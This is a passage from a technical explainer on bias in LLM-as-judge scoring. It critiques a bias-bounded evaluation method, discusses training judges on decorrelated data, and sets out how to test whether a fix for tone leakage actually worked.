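Another approach is to limit how far a bias can move the scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adapted this idea from differential privacy, a method that protects individuals in a dataset by adding random noise to published results. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The judge scores a fixed batch of answers.
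2. A program makes a random change that shouldn't affect the ratings, such as reformatting one answer, and the judge scores the batch again. Repeating this many times gives Δ, the root-mean-square distance between the original and the new list of scores.
3. Each score x moves toward a central value μ, becoming αx + (1 − α)μ. A smaller α means more shrinkage.
4. The program adds a small amount of random noise to each score.

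The guarantee is that a random change of the tested kind will move the final list of scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In the standard version, this requires

τ > αΔ √(2/δ)

and noise below a certain limit.

Suppose reformatting an answer typically changes its score by half a point, so Δ is 0.5, and the researcher chooses a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. The square root is then 14.1, so α must be below 0.071. Meeting the guarantee therefore reduces the resolution of the scores. Two answers that were 3 points apart before the procedure will be at most 0.21 points apart after it, ignoring the noise.

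The guarantee comes mostly from the shrinkage, since the theorem sets an upper limit on the noise but no lower limit and would hold with almost none. Uniform shrinkage reduces the effect of accuracy by the same factor as the effect of tone. If α is 0.07, the leaky judge's coefficients fall from 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone to 0.042 and 0.021. Tone still counts half as much as accuracy, so the judge still ranks the same confident, inaccurate answers too high. The procedure is therefore better at stopping people from reading too much into small differences than at reducing leakage relative to the signal. Reporting Δ next to the original scores would serve a similar purpose.

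The guarantee also has a narrow scope:

- It applies to one judge, one batch and the kinds of change that the researcher tested. It covers an unknown bias only if the effect of that bias is no larger than the measured ones.
- It compares batches that differ in a single answer. A model that makes all 500 of its answers sound more confident falls outside it.
- The researcher has to estimate Δ from a sample of changes. If the estimate is too low, the true failure probability can exceed δ.

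Feuer and colleagues tested the procedure with four judges on Arena-Hard Auto. The correlation between the adjusted scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and it exceeded 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. But the original rankings include whatever bias the judges had, so a high correlation shows only that the procedure preserved the order of the models. It is also unclear what tolerance they used, since the abstract gives 0.5 and the description of the settings gives 0.05.

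The guarantee for covering every measured bias at once requires using the largest sensitivity, but the experiments used a root-mean-square average, which is usually smaller. If three sensitivities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.53, so the guarantee may not hold for the largest bias.

### Training on decorrelated items

A judge can learn to rely on tone even when every label in its training data is correct. Suppose the judge detects accuracy with a reliability of only 0.7, and accuracy and confident tone correlate at 0.6 in the training items. The best prediction of an answer's true accuracy then gives tone a weight of 0.24, because among answers that look equally accurate to the judge, the more confident ones are more likely to be right. Training that rewards correct predictions will push the judge toward that weight.

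If the properties are uncorrelated in the training items, the best weight for tone is zero. This slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary answers, where the correlation with the truth falls from 0.86 to 0.84. As with an orthogonal test set, the rare combinations must come from the same source as the common ones, or the model might learn to recognise the source. The labels must also be free of leakage, or the model will learn the leakage from them.

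Existing training data can be far from this ideal. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. That correlation gives a variance inflation factor of 8.6, so a model can learn little from these labels about how the two properties differ. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, was trained partly on these labels. It doesn't necessarily confuse the two properties, since most of its training data came from elsewhere.

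### Checking that a remedy worked

A lower correlation between the judge's ratings is poor evidence that a remedy worked. The next table shows four invented remedies applied to the leaky judge. The judge's confidence rating is 0.8B plus random error throughout, and length is unrelated to accuracy and tone. The first three numeric columns show how much the accuracy rating changes when each property changes by one standard deviation, and the last shows the correlation between the accuracy and confidence ratings.

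| Remedy | Accuracy | Tone | Length | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Adds random error | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Shrinks all ratings | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Replaces tone with length | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Removes most of the leakage | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 |

Identifying the remedy that works requires measuring the full set of effects. The correlation is nearly the same for that remedy as for the one that only adds random error and the one that swaps one contaminating property for another. Measuring only the leakage from tone isn't enough either, because that leakage falls to a third when all the ratings shrink.

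A sound check therefore goes as follows:

1. Choose the remedy on one set of items and test it on another. If a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts and each leakage estimate has an independent standard error of 0.04, the best one will look about 0.07 better than average by luck.
2. Edit the tone of the fresh items without changing their claims, and measure the leakage with and without the remedy. Include edits in both directions, since an instruction to ignore tone can turn a preference for confident wording into a penalty.
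3. Edit the accuracy of the same items. The judge's response should be as strong as before, relative to the spread of its ratings.
4. Edit other properties that could have taken over, such as length, formatting and vocabulary.
5. Run the original prompt twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much the results change without any remedy.
6. Compare the ratings of ordinary, unedited answers with a good reference, to find out what the remedy costs in normal use.

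Testing whether a remedy reduces leakage takes more items than detecting the leakage. A hundred edited pairs are enough to detect the leaky judge's leakage of 0.3. If a remedy halves that leakage and the random errors are independent, the improvement of 0.15 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero with the same number of pairs. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 470 pairs.

The result may not carry over to the next version of the judge. Sunkavalli found that average scores on the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and shifted by 19 to 125 points in four other version changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. Those figures are for changes in severity. Detecting a change in leakage would probably take more items, because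 it is a difference between differences. The edited pairs from the original check are a natural set to keep for this.
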